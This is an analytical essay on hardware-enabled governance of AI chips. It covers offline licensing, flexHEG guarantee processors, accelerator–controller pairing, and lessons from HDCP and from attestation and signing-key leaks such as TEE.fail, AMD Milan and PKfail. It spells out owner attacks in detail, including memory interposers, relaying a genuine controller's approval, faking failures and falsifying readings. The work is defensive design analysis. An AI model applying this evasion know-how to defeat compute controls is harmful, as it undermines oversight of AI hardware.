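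3. The block checks the licence with a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, it raises its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its job.

The authority doesn't have to send a signal to turn a chip off, which matters because a smuggler could keep the chip shielded and disconnected. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

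In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, so the authority would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. If the authority lost all copies of its private keys, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences should also last for days, so that a short communication failure doesn't stop the chips.

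Petrie would also include blocks of different designs, in case someone broke the signature algorithm. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce selects the 50 that each monthly licence must contain. Over five years, about 100 licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about half of the 50 bits in the next licence and have to guess the other 25. Trying all of the roughly 34 million possibilities would take about a year at one per second.

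### Sealing a controller in with the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (**flexHEG**) include a separate controller called the guarantee processor. It monitors the accelerator, checks that its work follows agreed rules, and signs a certificate confirming this. Outsiders could then verify compliance without seeing the developer's model or data.

Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing servers by replacing one of their parts. The management module is a good candidate because it is a plug-in card that already measures power use and isn't critical to the server's speed. It might also be able to read the accelerator's memory, but an owner might be able to falsify what it reads fairly easily. A network card is harder to bypass because traffic between servers passes through it. Modern network cards can handle 100 gigabytes per second and have their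 own processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so these accelerators apparently don't require a card from Nvidia.

The guarantee processors also have to recognise each other, because the rules may concern work that is spread over thousands of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne call their procedure encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, giving each device's identifier.
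2. Each guarantee processor finds the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance system, which can refuse permission or set limits, or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it.
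6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that the sender is approved.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

An unapproved device can't join because it never receives a session key it can decrypt. Petrie and Aarne make the check in step 6 optional, but without it a recipient would not know who sent the session key, since anyone can encrypt a message with a public key.

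The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table of public keys. Nvidia already supports something similar for customers who verify GPUs in data centres with no internet connection. HDCP 1 also relied on a table, but the licensor had to keep it secret. The flexHEG table can be public, but it must be protected against false entries, which would make the other devices accept a forged guarantee processor. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table. Others could compare the tables, so no single company or government could secretly add a device.

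Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load.

An owner could still disconnect the guarantee processor and use the accelerator alone. To prevent this, flexHEG relies on a sealed enclosure with sensors that detect drilling or cutting. If someone breaks in, the enclosure could destroy the accelerator with a burst of high voltage from a capacitor. Another option is to derive a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, so that cutting the wall destroys the key and the device can no longer sign certificates or decrypt important data. The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each accelerator, which makes it harder to seal.

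### An accelerator that checks its controller

The designs place the check in different parts of the system, and none of them has the accelerator verify the identity of a separate controller.

| Design | Who checks | What they check | Whose key they trust | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 attestation | Customer's software | GPU and its firmware | Nvidia's | Customer withholds data |
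| TPM guidance | Remote verifier | Processor and TPM | Both chips' manufacturers' | Verifier rejects the pair |
| Fixed set | Accelerators | Each other | Probably the chipmaker's | Connection is slow |
| Offline licensing | Accelerator | Licence | Licensing authority's | Performance falls to 1% |
| Embedded off-switches | Security blocks | Licence | Licensing authority's | Blocks stop working |
| flexHEG clusters | Guarantee processors | Each other | Those in the table, usually from the chipmaker | Device can't read the data |

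Engineers could probably build an accelerator that checks its controller by combining parts of these designs. The accelerator would open an SPDM session, as the customer's software does with an H100, and the controller would reply with its certificates and a signed report on its firmware. The accelerator would check these against a root key stored in its own circuits. It would have to repeat the check regularly, because otherwise the owner could remove the controller after start-up. To make the accelerator's operation depend on the check, each success could raise a usage allowance like the one in Petrie's security blocks.

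## Keys taken from other vendor-rooted systems since 2022

People have taken keys from certificate systems too, even though these systems don't have the mathematical flaw that exposed HDCP 1's master key. Since 2022, researchers have extracted device keys from server processors, and companies have lost signing keys through break-ins and carelessness.

A device key proves the identity of one device, so anyone who steals it can pose as that device. A company uses a signing key to approve software for many devices, so anyone who steals it can write software that all of them accept as the company's own. (Device keys also sign, but only statements about one device.) The two need different protection because a device key sits in the owner's building, where the owner can attack it in private, while a signing key should never leave the company.

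### Attestation keys from server processors

Intel's and AMD's server processors have protected modes that encrypt a customer's data in memory. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In each mode, the processor also produces signed attestation reports that trace back to Intel or AMD. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists a processor with such a mode as a requirement for Nvidia's own confidential mode, on both the H100's generation of GPUs and the next.

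Because server memory comes on plug-in modules, someone with access to the motherboard can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the processor and observe the data passing between them. The data is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when an encrypted value repeats, and the pattern of repeats can reveal a secret.

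*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness in the encryption one of the fundamental problems of the server designs. Intel's earlier version for personal computers didn't have it, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption in the server version to protect up to a terabyte.

Two groups published attacks on server memory in 2025. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer that only monitors memory traffic. Their first attack, WireTap, extracted the key material behind SGX's attestation from servers with DDR4 memory, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer that actively misdirects the processor's memory requests and costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.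 It let them read and change SGX-protected memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that both methods could be used to attack SGX attestation keys.

The Georgia Tech and Purdue team extended its work to the newer DDR5 memory under the name TEE.fail. Earlier research had put the cost of an interposer set-up at around $170,000, but the team's set-up again cost less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues used it to recover an Intel processor's Provisioning Certification Key, a device key used to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The machine had Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate", at the time.

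With this key, the researchers could sign reports about any software, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report that passed at the highest rating despite its nonsensical measurements. According to the post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

On a recent AMD processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted only a signing key that belonged to software running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack exposed a customer's secret but not the key the processor uses to prove its identity.

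### A genuine GPU in the wrong computer

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU. They obtained an attestation from a genuine Nvidia GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. This let them run two applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface, that passed Nvidia's check despite having no protection.

The GPU's certificates were all valid. They proved that a genuine GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was in the computer doing the work. The customer had to rely on the processor's report for that, which the researchers could forge. The Trusted Computing Group's draft, described in the previous section, addresses a similar problem by putting the security chip's public key in the processor's certificate. That would help here only as long as the processor's own key stayed secret.

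The H100's identity key may be harder to reach in this way. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that Nvidia destroys every copy of the key outside the GPU during manufacture. The GPU's memory is also in the same package as the chip, so there is no socket for an interposer. But these protections don't help a customer whose software accepts an H100 report from the wrong machine.

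Nertney lists protection against basic physical attacks among the H100's goals, and says that interposers on the memory bus should not leak data or code. But the H100 relies on the processor's encryption to protect data in the server's main memory. Nvidia was therefore promising customers a protection that depended on Intel and AMD, and neither company offers it.

### "Out of scope"

Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025), issued the day the attack became public, says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had also decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It pointed out that a 2021 paper by its engineers had already described the limits of the encryption. AMD took the same position. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*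 (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from the Leuven group.

This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud, where the provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. But Chuang and colleagues found that some customers used the processors for a purpose the manufacturers had excluded. Several blockchain networks let strangers join with their own servers and relied on attestation to prevent cheating. The adversary was the server's owner, as in AI chip governance.

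The manufacturers can't do much about processors they have already sold. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated it could not fix the memory encryption with an update. Intel does recommend an optional integrity check for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but only some newer processors have it. It also suggests that owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control, so that customers can judge how well those machines are guarded. Some blockchain networks have begun checking that a processor is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors on a list.

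These measures can work, but customers now need to know who has the machine before they can trust its signature. They had wanted attestation so that they would not have to trust whoever had the machine.

### A root seed taken by software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack did not require opening the server.

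AMD had designed this key so that someone who stole it through a flaw in old firmware could not pass the chip off as an updated one. Each chip has a secret root seed and calculates a different key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly. A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Versions run from 0 to 255, and older versions get more rounds of hashing. For one layer of firmware, the value for version 11 takes 244 rounds and the value for version 10 takes 245. Someone who breaks version 11 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 10, but can't reverse a hash to get the value for version 12.

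The scheme works only if the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin first used a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the chip's security processor to run their own code on it. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, and they used this gap to recover the seed. With the seed, they could calculate the chip's key for every firmware version and forge reports that the chip was fully up to date.

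AMD's notice about the first step, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, describes it as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware makes impossible. This holds only while the chip runs modern firmware, and a dishonest operator can reinstall the old firmware because the permanent start-up code doesn't prevent this. AMD had created the separate keys so that customers could detect such a downgrade, but the stolen seed lets the operator hide it.

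In response to the second step, AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depended on a flaw already disclosed. This reply is less convincing than the one about interposers, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from an operator who controls all the software on the server, and the attack requires only that control.

AMD sometimes fixes vulnerabilities that it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described another problem that Shen had reported. AMD said the attack required physical access and was out of scope, but it had released fixes for Milan and later generations, starting in November 2025. For the fuses, Shen and Qin recommend hardware write protection, which would help only future chips.

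### Nvidia's code-signing certificates, 2022

Signing keys have usually leaked without anyone opening a chip. In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The data it published included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining that the company had built into some of its gaming cards.

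Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that older hardware would keep working. Within days, people had used them to sign malware. The certificates were useful against Windows computers generally, including those without an Nvidia card, because Windows checked the signature. They would not have let anyone load altered firmware onto a GPU, because the GPU checks firmware itself.

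Revoking the certificates was awkward because it would also have blocked Nvidia's genuine old drivers. Microsoft advised administrators to set their own rules about which Nvidia drivers Windows could load. Computers without such rules continued to accept the old signatures.

### MSI's firmware keys, 2023

In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message stole about 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and keys from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. After failing to get a ransom, the group published the data. The firmware security company Binarly searched it for private keys, and Ducklin (2023) lists what the company found:

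- 27 keys that could sign firmware updates for 57 MSI products
- 4 keys for Intel Boot Guard on 116 MSI products
- 1 Intel key that could control firmware debugging on 11 motherboards

Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* also gives 116 for the Boot Guard products, but Binarly (2023) gives 166 in a later article. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

Boot Guard checks a computer's start-up firmware before the processor runs it. The computer's maker generates a key pair and permanently records a fingerprint of the public key in the hardware, so neither an attacker nor the maker can change which key that computer accepts. MSI could use a new key for new products, but the affected ones would continue to accept firmware signed with the stolen key. A thief would still need a way to install that firmware.

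The MSI breach also affected manufacturers that had not been careless with the key themselves. The 11 motherboards that accepted the Intel debugging key came from HP, Lenovo, Star Labs, AOPEN and CompuLab, according to a comment quoted in ReversingLabs' *MSI UEFI key breach*. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* reports that several manufacturers had also used the same Boot Guard keys, and that Binarly was still finding leaked keys on its customers' devices.

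### PKfail, 2024

In the PKfail case, no one had to break into the affected computer makers to obtain the key. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers, generated test keys for Secure Boot, the system that checks a computer's operating system before it starts. AMI probably supplied them as examples, according to Binarly (2024). The computer makers were supposed to replace them with their own keys before selling their computers, but many didn't.

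The private half of one test key then appeared in a public GitHub repository. *PKfail* (2024), the slides of a talk about the discovery, dates the repository to January 2023. Its owner deleted it in May, and AMI had the remaining copies removed from GitHub in June, but the Internet Archive had already saved one. Computer makers kept releasing firmware with the key for at least another year.

BeyondMachines' *Binarly warns of vulnerability allowing hackers with physical access to devices* reports that Binarly identified more than 200 affected devices, from laptops to servers, sold by companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Their firmware dated from 2012 to 2024. According to the talk, the leaked key dates back only to 2018, so the earlier firmware presumably contained other test keys.

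Secure Boot has its own revocation list, a database of forbidden software. But this key was the Platform Key, the top key in each computer's Secure Boot system, which controls changes to that list. Binarly's *PKfail* explains that a thief with the private key can alter both that list and the list of trusted software. The thief also needs privileged access to the computer.

Unlike MSI's Boot Guard keys, a Platform Key can be replaced. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, recommends installing the manufacturer's latest firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the key. Someone has to install the new key on every machine, and BeyondMachines notes that nobody knows how many customers have done so. Most owners of these computers would want the new key because it protects them from attackers, but the owner of a restricted accelerator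 might prefer to keep the compromised one.

### One chip, one product line or every device

| Key lost | What it was good for | Could revocation or replacement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor's certification key | One processor's identity | Yes, if Intel learns which processor |
| AMD Milan root seed | One processor's identity, with any firmware version | Yes, if AMD learns which processor |
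| MSI's Boot Guard keys | 116 or 166 products | Not on products already sold |
| AMI's test key | Products from many manufacturers | Yes, on machines whose owners update |
| Nvidia's code-signing keys | Windows computers that accepted old drivers | Partly, but genuine drivers would stop working |

None of these losses exposed a root key belonging to Intel, AMD or Nvidia, so none had the reach of the HDCP master key, which could create new identities for a whole industry. The lost signing keys came closest. AMI's test key, for example, was at the top of Secure Boot's key hierarchy on each affected computer, but had no authority over computers whose makers had replaced it.

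An attacker can sometimes get a processor to accept unauthorized code without stealing the signing key. Shen and Qin describe EntrySign, an attack on AMD processors that exploited weak cryptography in how they verified microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD's signing key remained secret, but attackers could load their own microcode until AMD issued updates.

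The lost device keys had the smallest reach, but the methods used to take them could be applied much more widely. The TEE.fail equipment could be used on one server after another, and Shen and Qin's software could be run on other Milan processors with the same flaws. Revoking one key does little against an owner with a thousand more processors of the same type. The manufacturer could reject the whole product line, but honest owners would then lose attestation too.

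Customers' system designs can also increase how much data a stolen device key exposes. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, gave every participating server the same master key and relied on SGX to keep it hidden. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data without an attack on any other server.

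## Which HDCP failures could recur between accelerators and their controllers

Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the RAND and CNAS proposals, called limits built into AI chips "conceptually very similar" to digital rights management (DRM), the family of systems that includes HDCP. Some of HDCP's failures came from its unusual mathematics, and others came from the attacker owning the equipment, as an attacker would also own the accelerators.

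In the design to be tested, an accelerator computes only while a separate controller keeps proving, with a vendor-rooted key, that it is genuine. The owner wants to escape the controller's limits, and the simplest way would be to attach a fake controller that approves everything.

| HDCP failure | Could it recur? | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 device keys revealed the master key | No, if every controller has its own random key | Ordinary public-key signatures | Very little |
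| One copied device key worked with any source | Yes, if accelerators accept any genuine controller | Pairing | Harder repairs |
| A whole product line had the same built-in secrets | Yes | A different secret in each chip | More work in the factory |
| The master key let anyone make new devices | Yes, if someone steals the root key | Several parties must sign | Slower decisions and vetoes |
| A genuine display elsewhere could pass the distance check | Yes, and more easily | Tighter timing, or a controller that handles the data | New hardware |
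| Revocations reached only owners who wanted new films | Yes, and more easily | Licences that expire | Outages, and power over the owner |
| The old version stayed in use | Yes | Waiting for old chips to become obsolete | Years |

### Calculating the root key

HDCP 1's weakness was that all its device keys came from one table. Controllers with independent random keys, like HDCP 2's sinks, would avoid this weakness, because an attacker could not use extracted keys to work out the others, however many they had. A vendor could reintroduce it only by mistake, such as by using a faulty random number generator or a careless formula that computes every controller's key from one stored number.

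The remedy also now takes up little of a chip. HDCP's designers had fewer than 10,000 logic gates for the whole system, while Petrie cites circuits of fewer than 9,000 gates for a modern signature algorithm. Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of about 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who measure power use. But ten times that budget would still be only 0.0005% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

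An attacker could still try to calculate the root private key from the root public key, which every accelerator contains. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with ordinary computers at the key lengths now in use, but a large quantum computer might manage it. A public key wired into a chip can't be replaced, so Petrie proposes making some of the different security blocks in each chip resistant to quantum computers.

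### One copied key or one shared secret

If accelerators accept any controller with a valid certificate, an owner who extracts one controller's private key could put it, with the certificate, into a program that completes the handshake and approves everything. An owner with 10,000 accelerators could then run one copy of the program for each. Every accelerator would receive a valid certificate and a correct signature, and could not detect that the other 9,999 were receiving the same certificate. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same weakness in location checks, where an owner who can read a chip's private key can load it onto a second chip, which then answers from somewhere else.

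Accelerators that work together could exchange their controllers' identifiers and stop working if any two matched. The owner would then need a different key for each accelerator in a cluster, but could reuse those keys in another cluster. Pairing each accelerator with one controller prevents reuse both within and between clusters, because the accelerator accepts only that controller's key.

Pairing helps much less if the controllers share a secret, as Nvidia's 2010 graphics cards did, because the second key costs far less to extract than the first. A shared bug can have the same effect. Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack should at least grow in proportion to the number of chips. It does if the attacker must use custom equipment to extract a unique key from each chip, but not if all the chips run firmware with the same exploitable flaw.

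Designers are often tempted to share secrets because it saves work. In the flexHEG procedure for forming clusters, each device encrypts its outgoing data with one session key for all recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that someone who compromises one recipient can use that key to read the sender's data or forge its messages. To limit forgery, they suggest that the sender occasionally use its private key, which it doesn't share, to sign a fingerprint of what it has sent.

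Manufacturers can easily give every controller its own secret, though this adds a step in the factory. Removing every bug the controllers share is harder, and the owner may prefer to leave them unfixed.

### What pairing adds to the cost of an attack

A hypothetical example shows how much pairing might matter. Suppose an attacker who wants to free 10,000 accelerators spends $1 million developing a way to extract controller keys, and then $2,000 extracting each key.

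If accelerators accept any genuine controller, the attacker needs only one key, and the attack costs $1,002,000, or about $100 per accelerator. If each accelerator accepts only the controller it is paired with, the attacker needs 10,000 keys, one for each accelerator, and the cost rises to $21 million, or $2,100 per accelerator.

Pairing makes this attack 21 times as expensive, but it may still be cheap compared with the hardware. If an accelerator costs $30,000 (also an assumption), the attack adds 0.3% to that cost without pairing and 7% with it. If an accelerator costs $10,000, the attack adds 1% and 21%. If an unlicensed accelerator runs at 1% of its normal performance, as in RAND's offline licensing, removing the limit restores nearly all of its value, so an owner would gladly pay the extra 7%. The $21 million is only about 2% of the budget of the main adversary Petrie considers, a clandestine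 project with $1 billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and gives the cost per usable accelerator.

| Assumption | Any genuine controller | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100 | $2,100 |
| 100 accelerators | $10,020 | $12,000 |
| 100,000 accelerators | $10 | $2,010 |
| $20 per key | $100 | $120 |
| $30,000 per key | $103 | $30,100 |
| One extraction in ten destroys the controller | $100 | $5,667 |

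Pairing makes little difference to an attacker with only 100 accelerators, because the $1 million already comes to $10,000 for each one. It also makes little difference if software can extract the keys, as in Shen and Qin's attack on AMD processors, because each key then costs almost nothing to extract.

The last row shows that damage can cost an attacker more than extraction. With pairing, destroying a controller also makes a $30,000 accelerator useless, unless the vendor supplies a replacement. If one attempt in ten destroys the controller, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would lose 1,000 accelerators worth $30 million, more than all the extractions cost. A controller designed to erase its key when someone opens it could therefore deter attackers even if the erasure fails nine times out of ten.

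The attacker doesn't always need to free every accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a rule limits how many accelerators can work together, a few compromised devices could act as bridges, carrying training results between groups that are supposed to be separate. If the 10,000 accelerators are in groups of 100 and each group needs one bridge, the attacker needs only 100 keys, and even with pairing, the cost falls to $120 per accelerator.

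### Repairs and the power to refuse them

Hardware in large clusters fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that its training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Not all of these problems required a new part, but a data centre with 10,000 extra controllers would regularly have to replace some of them.

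With pairing, a technician can't replace a failed controller just by plugging in a new one, because the accelerator rejects the new controller until someone with authority approves it. The vendor could approve it by signing an order that names the accelerator, the new controller and a nonce generated by the accelerator. The nonce would stop the owner from reusing an old order. The vendor would also have to keep records and refuse to pair one controller with two accelerators. Otherwise, an owner who had extracted one controller's key could report 10,000 failures and have all 10,000 accelerators paired with that key.

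A more convenient rule would let an accelerator accept any controller in its group, so that one broken controller didn't stop it, but most of the security would be lost. If the eight accelerators in a server accept any of that server's controllers, the attacker in the example needs 1,250 keys instead of 10,000, and the cost falls from $2,100 to $350 per accelerator. If the group is a rack of 72 accelerators, the cost falls to about $128, little more than with no pairing. Giving each accelerator its own spare controller would avoid this loss of security but double the number of controllers.

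An authority could also keep the only record of which accelerator is paired with which controller, much as the Trusted Computing Group leaves it to a remote verifier to match processors with their security chips. The authority could issue each licence for one accelerator and one named controller, then update its records and issue a new licence after a repair. It would also notice if the same controller appeared in 10,000 requests. This is probably the most practical form of pairing, but it requires regular contact with the authority.

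An outage at the authority would then shut down the data centre too. Petrie recommends issuing licences that last for days and keeping backup channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If pairing were fixed in the chips, an outage would delay only repairs, though a long one would gradually shut down more accelerators.

The same dependence gives the vendor power over its customers. It can decline to approve replacement controllers and wait for the old ones to fail, without ever sending a shutdown signal. A government could order the vendor to do this to customers in another country. Ansari says the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept a few chip-producing countries having that much leverage.

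*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the flexHEG proposal, leaves open who would set a chip's rules, with options ranging from the owner alone to a quorum of states. An owner who sets the rules has little to fear from the vendor, but those rules can't restrain the owner.

### Splitting the root key

Someone with the private half of the root key could issue certificates for any number of fake controllers, much as anyone with HDCP's master key can make new device keys. Pairing limits the damage, because an accelerator that accepts only one named controller will reject any other, even one with a valid certificate. But if the root key also signs repair orders, the same person can pair every accelerator with a fake controller. The vendor should sign repair orders with a different key and protect it just as well.

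Companies can lose important keys without anyone attacking a chip, as the leaks from MSI and AMI show. One defence is to require signatures from several independent parties. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, a device calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, counts each signer once, and accepts the firmware when the count reaches a fixed number. An accelerator could check controllers' certificates in the same way.

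If any three of five parties can approve a certificate, a thief has to steal three keys, and the system still works if two are lost. Three parties who refuse to sign can block every new certificate. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but any one party could then block new certificates, and losing one key would block them permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different decisions. A small change to a setting might need a simple majority, while a complete firmware update might need a larger one.

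The parties also have to be able to trust each other not to misuse their signing keys. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove a party signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. A group large enough to approve updates could also remove the other parties from the list of signers. Ansari reports that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several countries are only concepts, without detailed designs.

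Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 1,000 accelerators, one stolen key would expose 1,000 accelerators instead of 10,000. A vendor could do this alone, without agreement between rival governments. But the keys would need to be protected separately, because a thief who broke into a single vault holding all ten could still expose all 10,000 accelerators.

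### A genuine controller somewhere else

An accelerator's owner may not need to steal a key to get around its controller. The owner could replace the controller with a small circuit board that forwards the accelerator's challenges to a genuine controller in another machine. That controller monitors an accelerator doing harmless work, so it signs its approval. The board passes the signed answers back, and the first accelerator runs without limits.

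Relaying is more useful against accelerators than it was against HDCP. Someone who relays an HDCP handshake to a distant television gets a picture on that television, but the relay receives only encrypted video. If an accelerator needs only its controller's approval to run, an attacker who relays that approval can use the accelerator.

Pairing doesn't prevent this, because the owner can move each accelerator's own controller to another machine and relay messages to it there. If a relay board cost $50 and development still cost $1 million, the attack in the example would cost $150 per accelerator instead of $2,100, not counting the machines the controllers monitor.

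Cloud security researchers are working on the same problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attack in which someone gets a genuine report from a machine they control and presents it with certificates that a trusted organisation has published. The verifier does not detect that the report and certificates come from different machines. *PRA-TLS* (2026) counters relays with a key that depends on the processor. One protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key and another decrypts it, which works only if both programs are on the same machine. A controller and accelerator on separate chips would not derive the same key this way.

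These defences are also designed for a weaker attacker than an accelerator's owner, who can physically access the hardware. *TEE Anchor* does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which ties a virtual machine's report to the server's start-up measurements, counters six software-only attacks.

A relayed answer has further to travel, so the accelerator could in principle detect a relay by timing it, but over short distances the normal variation in signing time would hide the extra delay. Twenty metres of cable to the next row of servers adds about 200 nanoseconds to the round trip, while a small security chip may take milliseconds to produce a signature. HDCP 2's limit of 7 milliseconds is 35,000 times longer than the 200-nanosecond delay.

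The two chips could do the slow calculation first, as HDCP 2 allows for slow sinks, and then time only the exchange of a few prepared bits. Even so, an ordinary connection inside a server can add hundreds of nanoseconds of delay. The chips would probably need dedicated wires and simple circuits that respond immediately. A vendor could build these into new accelerators but could not add them to old ones. The internet timing that O'Gara and colleagues discuss can help detect an accelerator in the wrong country, but it can't show whether a controller is in the wrong rack.

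A more promising defence is to make the controller handle data that the accelerator needs. In Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design, everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the controller. If the owner moves the controller to another room, the data has to go there too, so the controller still monitors the real work. The controller must be fast, since an H100 can exchange 128 gigabytes per second with the wider network. A network card could serve as the controller for work that spans several servers.

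### Revocation without new films

HDCP 1's revocation lists came with new films, but accelerators have no similar channel for receiving them. Owners supply their own data and programs, and some keep their machines offline for good security reasons.

Petrie and Aarne explain that voluntary updates are enough if a controller only reports how its owner uses the accelerator, because each report includes the version of the rules it follows. Outsiders can reject reports based on old rules. But if the controller is supposed to enforce new rules, the owner can avoid them by not installing the update.

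The proposed remedy is a licence that expires and specifies the oldest firmware version the device may use. The same licence could specify the oldest acceptable revocation list. An owner who rejected the new list would lose use of the accelerator when the current licence expired. Owners of offline machines could bring in licences through a data diode, which physically allows data to flow in only one direction.

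With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a revocation for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make outages more dangerous. The accelerator also needs a trustworthy way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne consider counting its working cycles instead, but an owner could then leave accelerators idle and save their permitted use for later.

Revocation only helps if someone knows which key to revoke. Someone who sells unlicensed HDCP devices has to advertise them, so the licensor can buy one and read its identifier, but the owner of a data centre would use forged controllers privately. If accelerators were paired with specific controllers, each forged controller would have the identity of the genuine one it replaced. The authority's records would then look normal, and someone would have to inspect the machines to find the forgeries.

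A flaw in a whole product line would be even harder to deal with. Revoking a popular model of controller could shut down data centres that businesses and hospitals depend on, so the authority might well leave the flawed controllers in use.

### Old chips and fallback modes

HDCP 1 devices remained useful after HDCP 2 arrived, and converter boxes could put new films back under the old system. An owner of older accelerators may not need a converter, because those accelerators can still do the computing. Rohlf argues that a mechanism of this kind offers no protection unless every GPU covered by the export controls has it, since an adversary will take the shortest path to computing power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of unrestricted accelerators keeps growing while designers work on the mechanisms.

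Petrie and Aarne, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that installed Nvidia computing power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that growth continued, every accelerator sold after a certain date had the check, and all the older ones kept working, the older ones would provide 43% of total computing power after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. But there would be just as many of them as before, so someone who wanted 10,000 unrestricted accelerators could still find them.

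Even if pairing makes an attack cost $2,100 per accelerator, it won't constrain a buyer who can get an equally useful unrestricted accelerator for less than the price of a restricted one plus the attack. Pairing becomes more valuable as older, unrestricted chips fall behind newer ones.

A fallback mode could give new accelerators the same kind of weakness. Petrie and Aarne consider one that guarantees a minimum level of performance no authority could take away, which would reassure owners who fear a shutdown. If that level were 20%, 10,000 restricted accelerators would still have the computing power of 2,000 unrestricted ones, enough to weaken the restriction considerably. The guarantee would also prevent the authority from patching a security flaw in the fallback mode without the owner's cooperation.

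A repair mode could undo pairing in the same way. If an accelerator accepts any genuine controller for a day after a failure, an attacker will try to fake a failure every day so that the pairing is never enforced.

### Genuine controllers with false readings

Even if each accelerator runs only with its own genuine controller, in the same machine and with current firmware, the owner can still feed the controller false information. Authentication confirms which controller is present but doesn't check whether its readings are true.

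HDCP had a similar problem with converter boxes, which used genuine certificates but falsely reported that they were not repeaters. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make genuine cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

How serious this is depends on the controller's job. A controller that only stores licences takes few measurements, so there is little to falsify. An owner who wants to deceive a network card has to disguise the work or find a route that avoids the card. Readings of the accelerator's memory are more exposed. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify them as they pass through other components. Ansari is also sceptical of using the performance counters in existing GPUs, which were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware.

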